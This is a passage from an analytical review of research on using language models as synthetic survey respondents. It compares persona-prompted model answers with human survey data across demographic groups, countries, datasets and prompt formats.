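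Across all the questions, accuracy was worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models shrank differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On specific questions, they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience but sharpened differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. The three models also distorted groups differently, sometimes on the same question.

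For example, suppose 60% of all respondents say they can get a medical appointment quickly, but only 50% of those on low incomes do. One model answers 60% for the low-income persona, which erases the gap and is 10 points too high. Another answers 35%, which exaggerates the gap and is 15 points too low. The second model gets the direction of the difference right, but its answer is less accurate than the survey average. A model that gets the overall average right is more accurate for a group than the survey average only if the difference it gives that group is in the right direction and less than twice the real one.

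Comparing a model given only a persona with the survey average is a little unfair to the model, because the average comes from the human answers, while the model has to predict both the average and how far the group differs from it. But for anyone who already has the survey's overall results, Ratto's comparison is the relevant one, and it favours leaving the persona out.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share was never more than 3.1 percentage points off for the whole population, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points. When the study split racial and ethnic groups by gender, the largest error rose to between 13.9 and 17.5 points, partly because smaller groups give noisier estimates. The most consistent errors exaggerated the differences between gender groups and between education groups. More runs would not have reduced these errors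 much, because Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of respondents.

Pew Research Center found some of the same patterns. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents were especially error-prone for Black adults and for Republicans, so high error is not limited to disadvantaged groups. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups. But *Necessary for What?* (2026), which used US surveys on economic inequality and national identity, found that models flattened the differences. Ratto's results by topic suggest that these two findings need not conflict.

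Some errors persist across developers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen (2026) tested four models from two families on US social attitudes and on values across countries. In all four, identity predicted attitudes far more strongly than it does among real people, for nearly every combination of question and group.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction right for 79.3 to 82.9% of 382 group differences that were larger than sampling noise, counting an answer that stayed at the national figure as half right. That is a good result, though a conventional statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%. The Claude models seem to have had the national figure as a starting point, since their answers matched it exactly for 14 to 20% of the differences. An ordinary persona prompt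 doesn't include that figure, which may explain much of the contrast with Ratto's result.

### The developer's country

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that Chinese and American models have the values of their home countries, using five models from each. The American models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, and the Chinese models were DeepSeek V2.5, GLM-4 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each model answered Hofstede's 24 questions as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of the countries' 20 languages.

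Both American and Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China. The Chinese models portrayed Americans better than the American models did, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. American models portrayed each country better when prompted in that country's language, but Chinese models showed the opposite pattern.

Three of the five American models came from OpenAI and three of the five Chinese ones were Qwen 2.5, so the comparison is largely between two companies, and "American" and "Chinese" are loose labels. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

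Sukiennik and colleagues favour training data as the explanation, because countries with more web content in their main language had better scores. The United States is so far ahead of the other 19 countries on both measures that it could produce most of the correlation by itself. Sukiennik and colleagues also counted all English text on the web towards the US total, including text written in Britain, India or Nigeria.

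*The American Ghost in the Machine*, a more recent test, separates default answers from cultural prompting. Luther and Brown had eight models answer the same 24 questions, first as "an average person" and then as an average person from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They asked each question 50 times at the highest temperature setting, calculated Hofstede's six scores, and added up the absolute differences from each country's published scores. The table shows how far each model's scores were from those of its developer's country.

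| Model | Developer's country | Distance by default | Position among the six countries | Distance when prompted as that country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | 195 | furthest | 114 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 | closest | 75 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 | closest | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 | closest | 109 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 181 | furthest | 131 |
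| Mistral Large | France | 224 | furthest | 212 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 314 | furthest | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 258 | furthest | 180 |

Five of the eight models gave answers that were further from their developer's country than from any of the other five countries. Naming the developer's country brought every model's answers closer to it, but models developed there were no better at answering as its people than models from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4 was the best at answering as a Chinese person, at a distance of 135, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was the worst. Mistral, a French model, ranked seventh out of eight on France.

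When Luther and Brown asked models to answer as an average French person, every model's answers were closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were a distance of 153 from France by default and 209 when prompted as French, but only 60 from the United States.

These distances depend partly on which other models were in the study. Hofstede's formulas include a constant for each dimension, which moves all the scores on it up or down together. Luther and Brown chose the constants so that the highest and lowest scores among their 56 combinations of model and prompt average 50. The highest indulgence score is 113, from Llama when prompted as French. Without that result, every other indulgence score would rise by about 10 points. Some positions in the table could easily change, such as Mistral's, whose six distances all lie between 179 and 224. DeepSeek-V3's distance is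 314 from China and 98 from the United States, and the order of those two is much less likely to change.

A smaller comparison by the company Transformer Lab also counts against the assumption. The Canadian news outlet The Logic reports that the company compared versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and Qwen with the World Values Survey, and the results suggest that American models may be closer to Canadian values than to American ones. The two countries are similar enough that a modest liberal lean in tuning might explain this.

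The developer's country could more plausibly affect results on political topics, because Chinese companies must comply with content rules. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The Chinese models did not all answer alike. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and listed documented areas of abuse. Ozerov tested default viewpoints, so the results don't show whether a model that avoids criticising Beijing by default would criticise it when given a dissident persona.

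### Rankings and the average

Sukiennik and colleagues found that the models' portrayals of the 20 countries clustered near a moderate global average, while the real countries were much further apart. Averaging ten models may explain part of the clustering, since errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did not show this clustering in *The American Ghost in the Machine*. Their scores varied a great deal from country to country, and Luther and Brown judged that the scores shifted too much.

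Clustering makes some countries look well represented by accident. On raw distance, India was the best-aligned country, simply because its scores lie near the global average. Sukiennik and colleagues tried to correct for this with a deviation ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{the country's distance from the global average}}{\text{the model's distance from the country}}$$

A higher ratio is better. The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13, China 0.87 and Bangladesh, in last place, 0.59.

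A model that gave the global average for every country would have a ratio of 1 everywhere, provided that the model's distance from each country and the average's distance are calculated the same way. Only five of the 20 countries scored above 1, and Japan, India and Spain did so by 0.03 or less. For the other 15, the models' portrayals were on average worse than the global average would have been, much like the group answers that Ratto tested.

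The ratio also corrects rankings of models less than rankings of countries. Its numerator depends only on the country, so for any one country, the models rank in the same order by the ratio as by raw distance. The ratio can change their overall order only by weighting some countries more than others. GLM-4, with 9 billion parameters, came first on both the ratio and raw distance.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* shows that a model can do well by ignoring the persona. Llama 3.1's default answers, used unchanged for every country, had a total distance of 699 from the six countries. When the eight models were prompted for each country separately, only GPT-4 had a lower total, at 668. The other seven ranged from 792 to 1,050. Prompting raised Llama's own total by 38%.

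*Population Fidelity* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. A baseline that gave every demographic group the centre of the survey's answers matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 tests. The models' median accuracy was 0.832, but their median score for reproducing the structure of differences between groups was only 0.060. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would mostly have shown which ones stayed near the centre.

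*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) scored models separately on three measures: how much they compressed the differences between societies, how well they reproduced the pattern of those differences, and how far their ratings were from people's within each society. It also calculated the last of these after removing any general tendency to rate too high or too low. Separate scores would make it possible to detect a model that gave every society the same rating, because it would show complete compression even if its average error was small.

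### Versions and silent updates

A model's developer doesn't reliably predict its results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, DeepSeek-V3 had the worst total distance of the eight models under cultural prompting, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 had the second best. OpenAI's newer model did worse than its older one, with GPT-4 ranking first and GPT-5 seventh. A ranking of developers from these data would therefore depend on which release represented each company.

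Newer versions are not reliably better. *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulated answers with a survey of 1,500 US adults for the polling firm Verasight. Upgrading to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, and adding voter turnout and an attitude question to the personas, did not reliably improve accuracy. Because these changes were made together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new version. Verasight also has a commercial interest in human surveys. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 hardly differed on the European group differences, with results within four percentage points of each other.

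Researchers can see when a model's version number changes, but the developer of a closed model can also change the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters without changing the name. Repeating an experiment after such a change tests a different system. Researchers can avoid this problem with open models by keeping a copy of the exact files.

*Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes how Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tried to measure stability over time. They repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's answers, so stable results do not prove accuracy. Three weeks is a short time in which to catch an update,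 so the effect of unannounced model updates on persona results is still mostly inferred from differences between named versions.

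## The choice of dataset, topic and questions

Changing the questions can affect a score more than changing the model. Hu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, on 20 datasets, using a scale where a uniform prediction scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Claude scored 78.0 on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and -38.2 on the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. This 116-point gap is nearly twice the gap between the average scores of Claude and the tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one of the weakest models.

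Datasets that look alike can also give very different results. On a second set of Moral Machine dilemmas, the "classic" ones, Claude scored 70.7. Among public opinion surveys, it scored 67.2 on Pew's US polls, 47.8 on Afrobarometer and 19.6 on Latinobarómetro. The models' ranking can change too. GPT-4.1 was six points behind Claude on average, but on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism it scored 61.9 to Claude's 27.0. Results were similarly uneven across Beck's seven datasets and Ratto's North American surveys.

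### What people do, and how much they disagree

Some of this variation comes from what the questions measure. The leading models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices, such as which of two gambles to take, where Claude scored 5.5. They also did badly on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism (-9.2 for Claude). Hu and colleagues suspect that tuning discourages models from imitating people with unattractive traits, but they did not test this separately.

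The same survey can be used for two different tests. Hu and colleagues used the International Social Survey Programme to test whether models could predict how a whole population's answers were distributed. *SocioBench* (2025) uses the same survey, but gives the model one respondent's profile and counts how often it picks that person's answer. A model could reproduce a 60-40 split perfectly and still predict poorly which people were in the 40%.

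The score also depends on how much people disagree, partly because it compares the model's error with that of a flat prediction. Suppose a model's predictions are off by 0.15 on average, measured by total variation distance. If a flat prediction would be off by 0.40, the model scores 62.5. If people's answers are so evenly spread that a flat prediction would be off by 0.10, the same error gives a score of -50. Some of the differences in score between datasets may therefore reflect how hard it is to beat a flat prediction, rather than how accurately the model predicts answers.

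How much people disagree on a question can also determine which model performs better. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models had an advantage on questions with near-consensus, but it disappeared when disagreement reached about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly spread). For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 means a split of roughly 76 to 24. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about tuning just by choosing different questions.

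### Two tests of Portuguese culture

Most comparisons between datasets change the country, language and scoring at once. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept all three the same in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*. They gave seven models two tests about Portugal, both in Portuguese and both scored by whether the expected answer appeared in a short free-text reply.

The first test, BLEnD-PT, consists of questions translated from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, and adapted to Portugal. BLEnD's questions name the country, as in "What is the most popular indoor sport in Spain?" Nine Portuguese students wrote the questions for the second test, Tuguesice-PT. The guidelines required each question to have a single factual answer that anyone raised in Portugal would know and that would be different in other Portuguese-speaking countries. The students also had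 to write conversationally and not mention Portugal, as in "Who was the first king?"

Branco and colleagues ran each test twice, once with only the question and once with an added instruction to answer as a Portuguese person born and raised in Portugal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Gervásio is a Llama model trained further on European Portuguese, and Sabiá is a model trained for Brazilian Portuguese.

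| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question only | Tuguesice-PT, persona | BLEnD-PT, question only | BLEnD-PT, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Sabiá 7B | 8.0 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |

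Without the persona, the models rank almost the same on both tests. Only Gemini and Gervásio 70B swap places, and that could be chance, since Gervásio leads by 13 questions out of 327 on Tuguesice-PT and Gemini leads by 8 out of 232 on BLEnD-PT.

The effect of the persona depends almost entirely on the test. It raised scores on Tuguesice-PT by 20 to 42 points. On BLEnD-PT, it changed six of the seven models' scores by less than four points and raised Sabiá's by 11. A researcher who used only BLEnD-PT would conclude that cultural prompting is nearly useless, even though it can more than double a model's accuracy on Tuguesice-PT.

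The likely reason is that BLEnD-PT's questions already contain the hint that the persona supplies. A model that reads "Who was the first king?" in Portuguese has to guess which country the question is about, unless it gets the persona prompt, which also states that the question refers to Portugal. Branco and colleagues make a related criticism of a Basque test, where local names in the questions point towards the answer.

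The persona also reverses the order of Gervásio and Llama at 70 billion parameters. Gervásio led by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT with the question alone, but Llama led by 2 when both had the persona. Gervásio's extra training may have done more to make it treat questions in Portuguese as questions about Portugal than to teach it facts about the country.

Branco and colleagues regard the 14-point lead as evidence that their guidelines produce a better test, since the same two models are less than 2 points apart on BLEnD-PT. But this evidence comes from only one pair of models. At 8 billion parameters, Gervásio leads by 1.5 points on one test and 1.3 on the other. The guidelines also told the writers to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar chatbots got wrong, which could lower the scores of general-purpose models more than Gervásio's. Three of the paper's authors also helped to develop Gervásio.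 None of this affects the persona result, which compares each model with itself.

The persona can also overlap with the questions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a test on the European Social Survey, described each respondent with 27 variables in an early design. The final design dropped seven of them because they overlapped with the questions the models had to answer. Keeping them would have made the personas seem more informative than they were.

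### Topics within one survey

Scores vary by topic even within a single survey. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared models with people from ten countries on 12 topics in the World Values Survey. It used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for finding what a group believes when there is no answer key.

Imagine marking an exam after losing the answers. Students who know the material will tend to agree with each other, while those who are guessing will not, so the pattern of agreement reveals both the probable answers and who knows them. The method applies the same idea to culture in three steps:

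1. Correlate every respondent's answers with every other respondent's.
2. Find the single pattern that best accounts for those correlations. Respondents who fit it closely get a high "competence" score, and the share of the variation that it explains shows how strong the consensus is.
3. Average the answers to each question, giving more weight to people with higher competence. The result is the group's consensus answer.

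Competence here means agreement with the majority, so a dissenter who knows the culture perfectly well gets a low score.

Ten models answered as someone from each country, using six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 simulated respondents per country. Pothugunta and Lalor worked out the consensus separately for the models and the people. The table shows seven of the 12 domains, with the countries split by ethnic diversity. "Matched" is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers were the same after rounding. "Extra agreement" is the strength of the models' consensus minus the strength of the people's.

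| Domain | Matched, more diverse countries | Matched, less diverse countries | Extra agreement, more diverse | Extra agreement, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.228 | 0.121 |
| Security | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.080 | -0.071 |
| Migration | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | -0.031 | -0.305 |
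| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Political culture | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.151 | 0.040 |

The models mostly gave the right consensus answers on religion and corruption, but agreed with each other more than people do. On science and technology, they also agreed too much, but usually on the wrong answers. In the less diverse countries, they agreed much less than people do on well-being. The sample well-being questions are about hardships people have experienced, such as how often the family had gone without enough food, rather than about their values. A model could therefore represent a country's values accurately and still get these questions wrong.

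Pothugunta and Lalor conclude that domain was the main influence on the results, ahead of the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. They base this on plots and do not estimate how much each factor contributed.

The domains also differ in their answer scales, which could explain part of the effect. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten. If the models' consensus differs from the people's by a tenth of the scale's length, the gap on a scale from 1 to 4 is 0.3 of a point, and the two will round to the same whole number about 70% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 10, the gap is 0.9 of a point, and they will match only about 10% of the time. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because the well-being questions also have four options and the models did poorly on them. The differences between the two groups of countries are even less certain.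 With five countries in each group, even the large gaps in matching on security and migration were not statistically significant after correcting for the 12 domains tested.

The larger models generally showed stronger consensus, especially in the more diverse countries. For this part of the analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor treated each model's answers to the six prompts as separate respondents, so a strong consensus mainly means that a model answers the same way however the prompt is worded, not that it represents those countries better. Rystrøm and colleagues had found that this kind of self-consistency goes with higher alignment scores, but a model can have one without the other. Llama 3 70B, one of the larger models, agreed least with the combined consensus in several domains.

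Doing well on one part of a questionnaire may not predict the rest, and Khan and colleagues found this even between Hofstede's dimensions.

### A few questions and a few people

An average over many questions can hide large changes on some of them. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey. They had Llama 2 13B (a model from 2023) and Qwen3 4B answer every question for each of about 2,350 respondents, with and without a persona built from eight attributes, including age, income, religion and ethnicity. This produced more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs per model.

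| | Exact matches, no persona | Exact matches, persona | Closeness, no persona | Closeness, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.627 | 0.627 |

Closeness gives partial credit for a near miss on questions with ordered options. Random answers would score 0.273 for exact matches and 0.537 for closeness. According to the paper's abstract, personas significantly degrade performance in many cases, but neither model's overall change was statistically significant.

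This is a poor result for the personas because the baseline is so weak. Without a persona, the model receives the same prompt for every respondent and, apart from a little random variation, gives the same answer. Its accuracy on a question is therefore roughly the share of Americans who chose that answer. With a persona, the model could have given a retired Protestant and a young atheist different answers, but it was still right about as often.

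Results barely changed on most questions. The largest changes were on a handful of questions and were bigger in Qwen than in Llama. On the question about confidence in the United Nations, the personas increased exact matches for both models, but only Qwen's answers became closer on average.

A swing like this can happen even if the model didn't understand the personas. Suppose 45% of people choose one option and 25% choose another. If the persona prompt moves the model's usual answer from the first to the second, accuracy drops by about 20 points, whoever the personas describe. Besides the demographic details, the persona prompt included a statement that the model was a survey respondent, which might be enough to change its usual answer on some questions.

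Taday Morocho and colleagues also found that the largest changes tended to occur in small groups. Qwen's exact-match rate rose from 0.336 to 0.395 for the four farm owners, but only from 0.394 to 0.396 for the 1,176 full-time workers. With 31 questions, the farm owners gave at most 124 answers, so their gain is about seven answers, and chance alone would produce larger swings in a group that small than in a large one. The finding that changes were concentrated on certain questions is better supported, because each question has over 2,000 respondents.

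### Producing an answer and recognising a group

An ordinary persona test gives the model a group and asks it to produce that group's behaviour. In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025) instead showed models the behaviour and asked which group it came from, a task they call inverse sociodemographic prompting.

Fifty readers from India, Mexico and the United States marked passages they found hard to understand in 57 English-language book reviews. Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Aya 23 8B) simulated those readers by marking the passages that someone from a given country would find difficult. Each model was then given passages marked by real or simulated readers and ranked the three countries from most to least likely to be the reader's. A model earned 1 for putting the right country first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so random guessing averages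 0.61.

The models were poor at producing the marks. They agreed with each other more than the readers agreed among themselves, and agreement between models and readers was lowest. Every model marked "FDA", the US drug regulator, as confusing, even for readers whose histories suggested they knew American culture. Some models also failed to mark "home run" for readers who probably didn't know baseball.

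Yet nearly all of them recognised real readers' countries better than chance. Pandey and colleagues had expected models to identify simulated readers' countries more easily, since models trained on similar data should share the same stereotypes. This was mostly true for Llama, Gemma and Aya. GPT-4o was consistently better with real readers, even when it had produced the simulated marks itself. This held whether it was given a single reader's marks on a review or those of all the readers from one country. The paper's abstract extends the GPT-4o result to models in general, which the detailed results do not support.

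GPT-4o therefore seems to have had some information about how these groups behave that it did not use when imitating them. A study that tested only imitation would have missed this. But recognition is an easier task, with three possible answers instead of any passage in a review, so a higher score does not prove deep knowledge of a culture. When the researchers combined all of one person's marks across the reviews, every model's score fell to around chance, so even good recognition of a country's readers was little help in placing an individual.

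### Answer format and language

Most studies of cultural alignment make models choose answers from a list, as surveys usually do with people. *Break the Checkbox*, by Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, found that models matched cultures better on the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questions when they could answer more freely. Changing the order of the options also made the models' answers inconsistent.

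In *The Culture Within*, however, models scored better with multiple-choice questions than with free answers. The two results can both be true, because one concerns closeness to survey values and the other whether an answer fits a situation. But since the effect of format varies, adding or subtracting a standard amount cannot correct for it.

The evidence on language is also mixed. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions* used only English, even for respondents who had answered the original survey in other languages. It cites evidence that prompt language can shift a model's cultural outputs, and one test in which language did not affect how well models predicted survey answers. These findings could both be true if changing the language changes the answers without making them more accurate.

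Hu and colleagues also used English versions of every question, so that a model's score would not depend on its command of other languages. Their results therefore can't show how well a model would simulate Peruvians in Spanish, for example. Rystrøm and colleagues instead used the language itself as the cultural cue. The Portuguese tests show a weakness of that approach, since models asked questions in Portuguese often failed to give the answer for Portugal until the prompt named the country.

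### What the model has already read

A model may also score well because it was trained on the material being tested. Branco and colleagues argue that tests of history, geography and famous artworks can't separate models well, because every developer trains on the same web pages. They did not measure this exposure, but they keep Tuguesice-PT off the open web to keep it out of training data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the same risk but think that asking for a whole distribution of answers largely avoids it, since a model can't just recall one correct option. This argument is weaker for opinion polls, because their publishers often release the percentages.

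Developers can also add cultural material on purpose by choosing which datasets to train a model on. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, asked whether simple properties of a training dataset could predict how much it would improve a model's cultural awareness. They took 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets, ranging from news articles to exam questions, and measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much the texts repeated themselves and how similar they were in meaning. They condensed these measurements into three scores per dataset. For each dataset, they then trained fresh copies of three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and tested every copy on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

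No property of the data was linked to better results for all the models. On one Arabic test of cultural knowledge, the first score, which mostly reflects similarity of meaning, correlated at 0.85 with Llama's results, -0.71 with Mistral's and 0.13 with DeepSeek's. The correlations also varied by language. On an easy test of cultural knowledge, the first score correlated negatively with results for all three models in Japanese, but in Arabic the correlation was negative for Llama and Mistral and positive for DeepSeek.

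With so few datasets, individual correlations are weak evidence. A correlation based on nine datasets has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Ten of the 111 Arabic correlations do, compared with the five or six that would be expected by chance. One of the Arabic training datasets, CIDAR, comes from the same project as two of the Arabic tests, so some models were probably trained on material similar to the tests.

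Masoud and colleagues therefore ran a more direct experiment. They selected texts with high values of a score, texts with low values and a random sample of the same size from five datasets per language, then trained the three models on each set. In Japanese, texts with high values of the first score beat the random sample in 8 of 15 comparisons and lost in 1, while texts with low values won 2 and lost 3. We would expect this pattern from a useful property, although five of the eight wins came from Llama.

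The Arabic result is harder to interpret because texts at both ends of the third score did well. High-end texts won 9 comparisons and lost 2, while low-end texts won 8 and lost 3. The property being scored may matter less than something the two selections share, or the random samples may have been unusually poor. Llama and Mistral did better with the high end and DeepSeek with the low end, so a developer who chose Arabic training data by testing it on Llama could easily choose the wrong data for DeepSeek.

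## What the persona prompt says

A researcher who wants a model to answer as a Hispanic woman can write "You are a Hispanic woman", present the same facts as a short interview, or imply them with the name "Ms. Garcia". Beck and colleagues found earlier that rewording a persona prompt could change as many labels as adding the persona did. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared the common ways of writing persona prompts on five models.

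### Nine ways to describe the same person

Lutz and colleagues sorted the prompts in 47 earlier papers by how they assign the role and how they signal the demographics. Thirty papers told the model directly who it was, 14 described someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and four used an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about gender and race. For the demographics, 26 papers used an explicit phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", 12 used a structured form such as "a person of gender 'female'", and four used a name. Some papers used more than one of these approaches. Combining the three roles with the three signals gives nine types of prompt, and Lutz and colleagues wrote each in two wordings.

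The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 32B and 7B, and Gemma 3 27B. They generated self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, each combining one of five racial or ethnic categories with one of three genders. They also answered 100 questions from Pew's US polls for eight of the groups, since the poll data have no nonbinary or Middle Eastern category.

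For the written texts, the main measure was the number of "marked words", which appear significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. "Resilience" and "strength" were marked for Black personas, and "heritage" for several groups. For the polls, the measure was opinion distance, the earth mover's distance between the model's answer probabilities and the group's real answers. Lower scores are better, and random answers score 0.25.

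The table shows the average effect of replacing an explicit phrase with a name, and of replacing a direct instruction with an interview. The last row is the regression's estimate of opinion distance for a White man described with an explicit phrase and a direct instruction.

| | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | OLMo-2 32B | OLMo-2 7B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words, name | -14.2 | -6.2 | -5.6 | -4.5 | -18.9 |
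| Marked words, interview | -11.6 | -6.1 | -3.7 | -3.5 | -15.3 |
| Opinion distance, name | 0.000 | +0.005 | -0.010 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Opinion distance, interview | -0.002 | -0.019 | -0.013 | -0.009 | -0.006 |
| Opinion distance, starting point | 0.273 | 0.196 | 0.209 | 0.151 | 0.276 |

Names and interviews both reduced marked words in every model, most of all in Llama 70B and Gemma, which had the most to begin with. The effects on the polls were much weaker. Interviews brought four of the five models significantly closer to people's answers, but by 0.019 at most, while the models' starting points differed by up to 0.125. Names made a significant difference in only two models, helping OLMo-2 32B and hurting Llama 8B.

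The paper recommends the interview format but is more cautious about names, which it calls "potentially useful but ethically fraught". Combining the two to get the least stereotyped persona may lose the interview format's improvement on the polls. In OLMo-2 7B, the interview format lowered the average opinion distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the interview stated the person's race and gender, but the distance stayed at 0.14 when the interview gave only a name.

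The effect of prompt format on the language of the self-descriptions depended heavily on the model. Every prompt was in English, but when OLMo-2 32B received "Think of a Hispanic woman" or the equivalent for another gender, it wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in another language. With the interview format, it wrote none in another language. In Llama 8B, the interview format instead raised the share of non-English self-descriptions for explicitly described Hispanic personas, from 8.3% under a direct instruction to 12.6%.

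Fewer marked words do not necessarily mean a more accurate persona. Lutz and colleagues assume that race and gender alone should not make self-descriptions differ, and they had no self-descriptions by real people for comparison. A name might reduce stereotypes because it is a weaker hint, or because the model associates it with a different group. Some models responded to surnames common among Black Americans by describing French people, including a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. When prompts used names, a classifier could still usually identify the group a text was meant to represent, even after the names and demographic terms had been removed from the text.

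The interview format also made Gemma more likely to drop the role and answer as an AI assistant. For some combinations of group and prompt, it did so every time. The analysis excluded these responses, so Gemma's improvement applies only to those in which it stayed in role.

Interview prompts therefore have decent support across models, but only on one US survey with the answer options in a fixed order. The study also has no baseline without a persona for the polls, so it shows that an interview works somewhat better than a direct instruction, but not that either works better than no persona. In Occhipinti and colleagues' rating tasks, which had such a baseline, the interview wording made tuned models do worse.

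### How a 7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion one

OLMo-2 7B did better than Llama 70B on four measures. Its texts had fewer marked words, varied more within each group and were harder to classify by group, and its poll answers were closer to people's. For most prompts and groups, poll answers from Llama 70B and Gemma 27B were no closer to people's than random answers were, and often they were further away.

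This seems to contradict the strong link between size and alignment that Occhipinti and colleagues found in tuned models. Overconfidence probably explains the difference. Llama 70B gave a single option more than 99.9% of the probability in 88% of cases. If a group splits 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question, a model that puts all its probability on the majority answer is off by 0.45, while one that splits it evenly is off by only 0.05.

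Llama 70B did well when scored on whether its most probable answer matched the group's most common one, but its probabilities reflected almost none of the disagreement within groups. The result is therefore good evidence against using its raw probabilities as a simulated poll, but weak evidence that it contains less information about these groups than a model a tenth of its size.

The temperature settings may have widened the gap. Lutz and colleagues adjusted the probabilities using each developer's recommended temperature, and any temperature below 1 makes a model look more certain. At 0.6, for example, a probability of 98.4% on one of two options becomes 99.9%. They checked that the probabilities matched the model's written answers, but only for OLMo-2 7B, which was not the model with the suspicious numbers.

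Size and family are also hard to separate with five models. In both families with two sizes, the smaller model had the lower opinion distance. But for marked words, the two OLMo models started at about the same level and both Llama models started higher, which looks more like a difference between developers than between sizes.

### Six ways to reveal the same user

A persona can also describe the user the model is talking to, rather than a role for it to play. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a model learns about a user affects conclusions about bias. Unlike in the simulation studies, the model here often should not react to the persona at all. For example, a user's race should not affect whether it judges a medical claim to be true.

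They used three kinds of cue, each in two versions:

- a name, placed either in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) or in the user's message
- an explicit statement such as "I am" followed by the attribute, in the same two places
- an earlier conversation, either written by a real person from the group or generated by a language model

Each of the ten personas had one attribute, either a gender, a race or ethnicity, or an age. The seven models were GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 (14B and 72B), Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) and Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). They gave about 10.5 million answers to 1,666 questions from four datasets. In one dataset, the models gave advice on medical, legal, political, salary and benefits questions. In another they checked medical claims, and in a third they judged whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong. In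 the fourth they wrote short texts on political issues, and another model rated the stance of each text.

Across all the questions, the choice of cue seems to matter little. The results for any two cues had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.96. Changing the model changed the answers more, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.88 between models.

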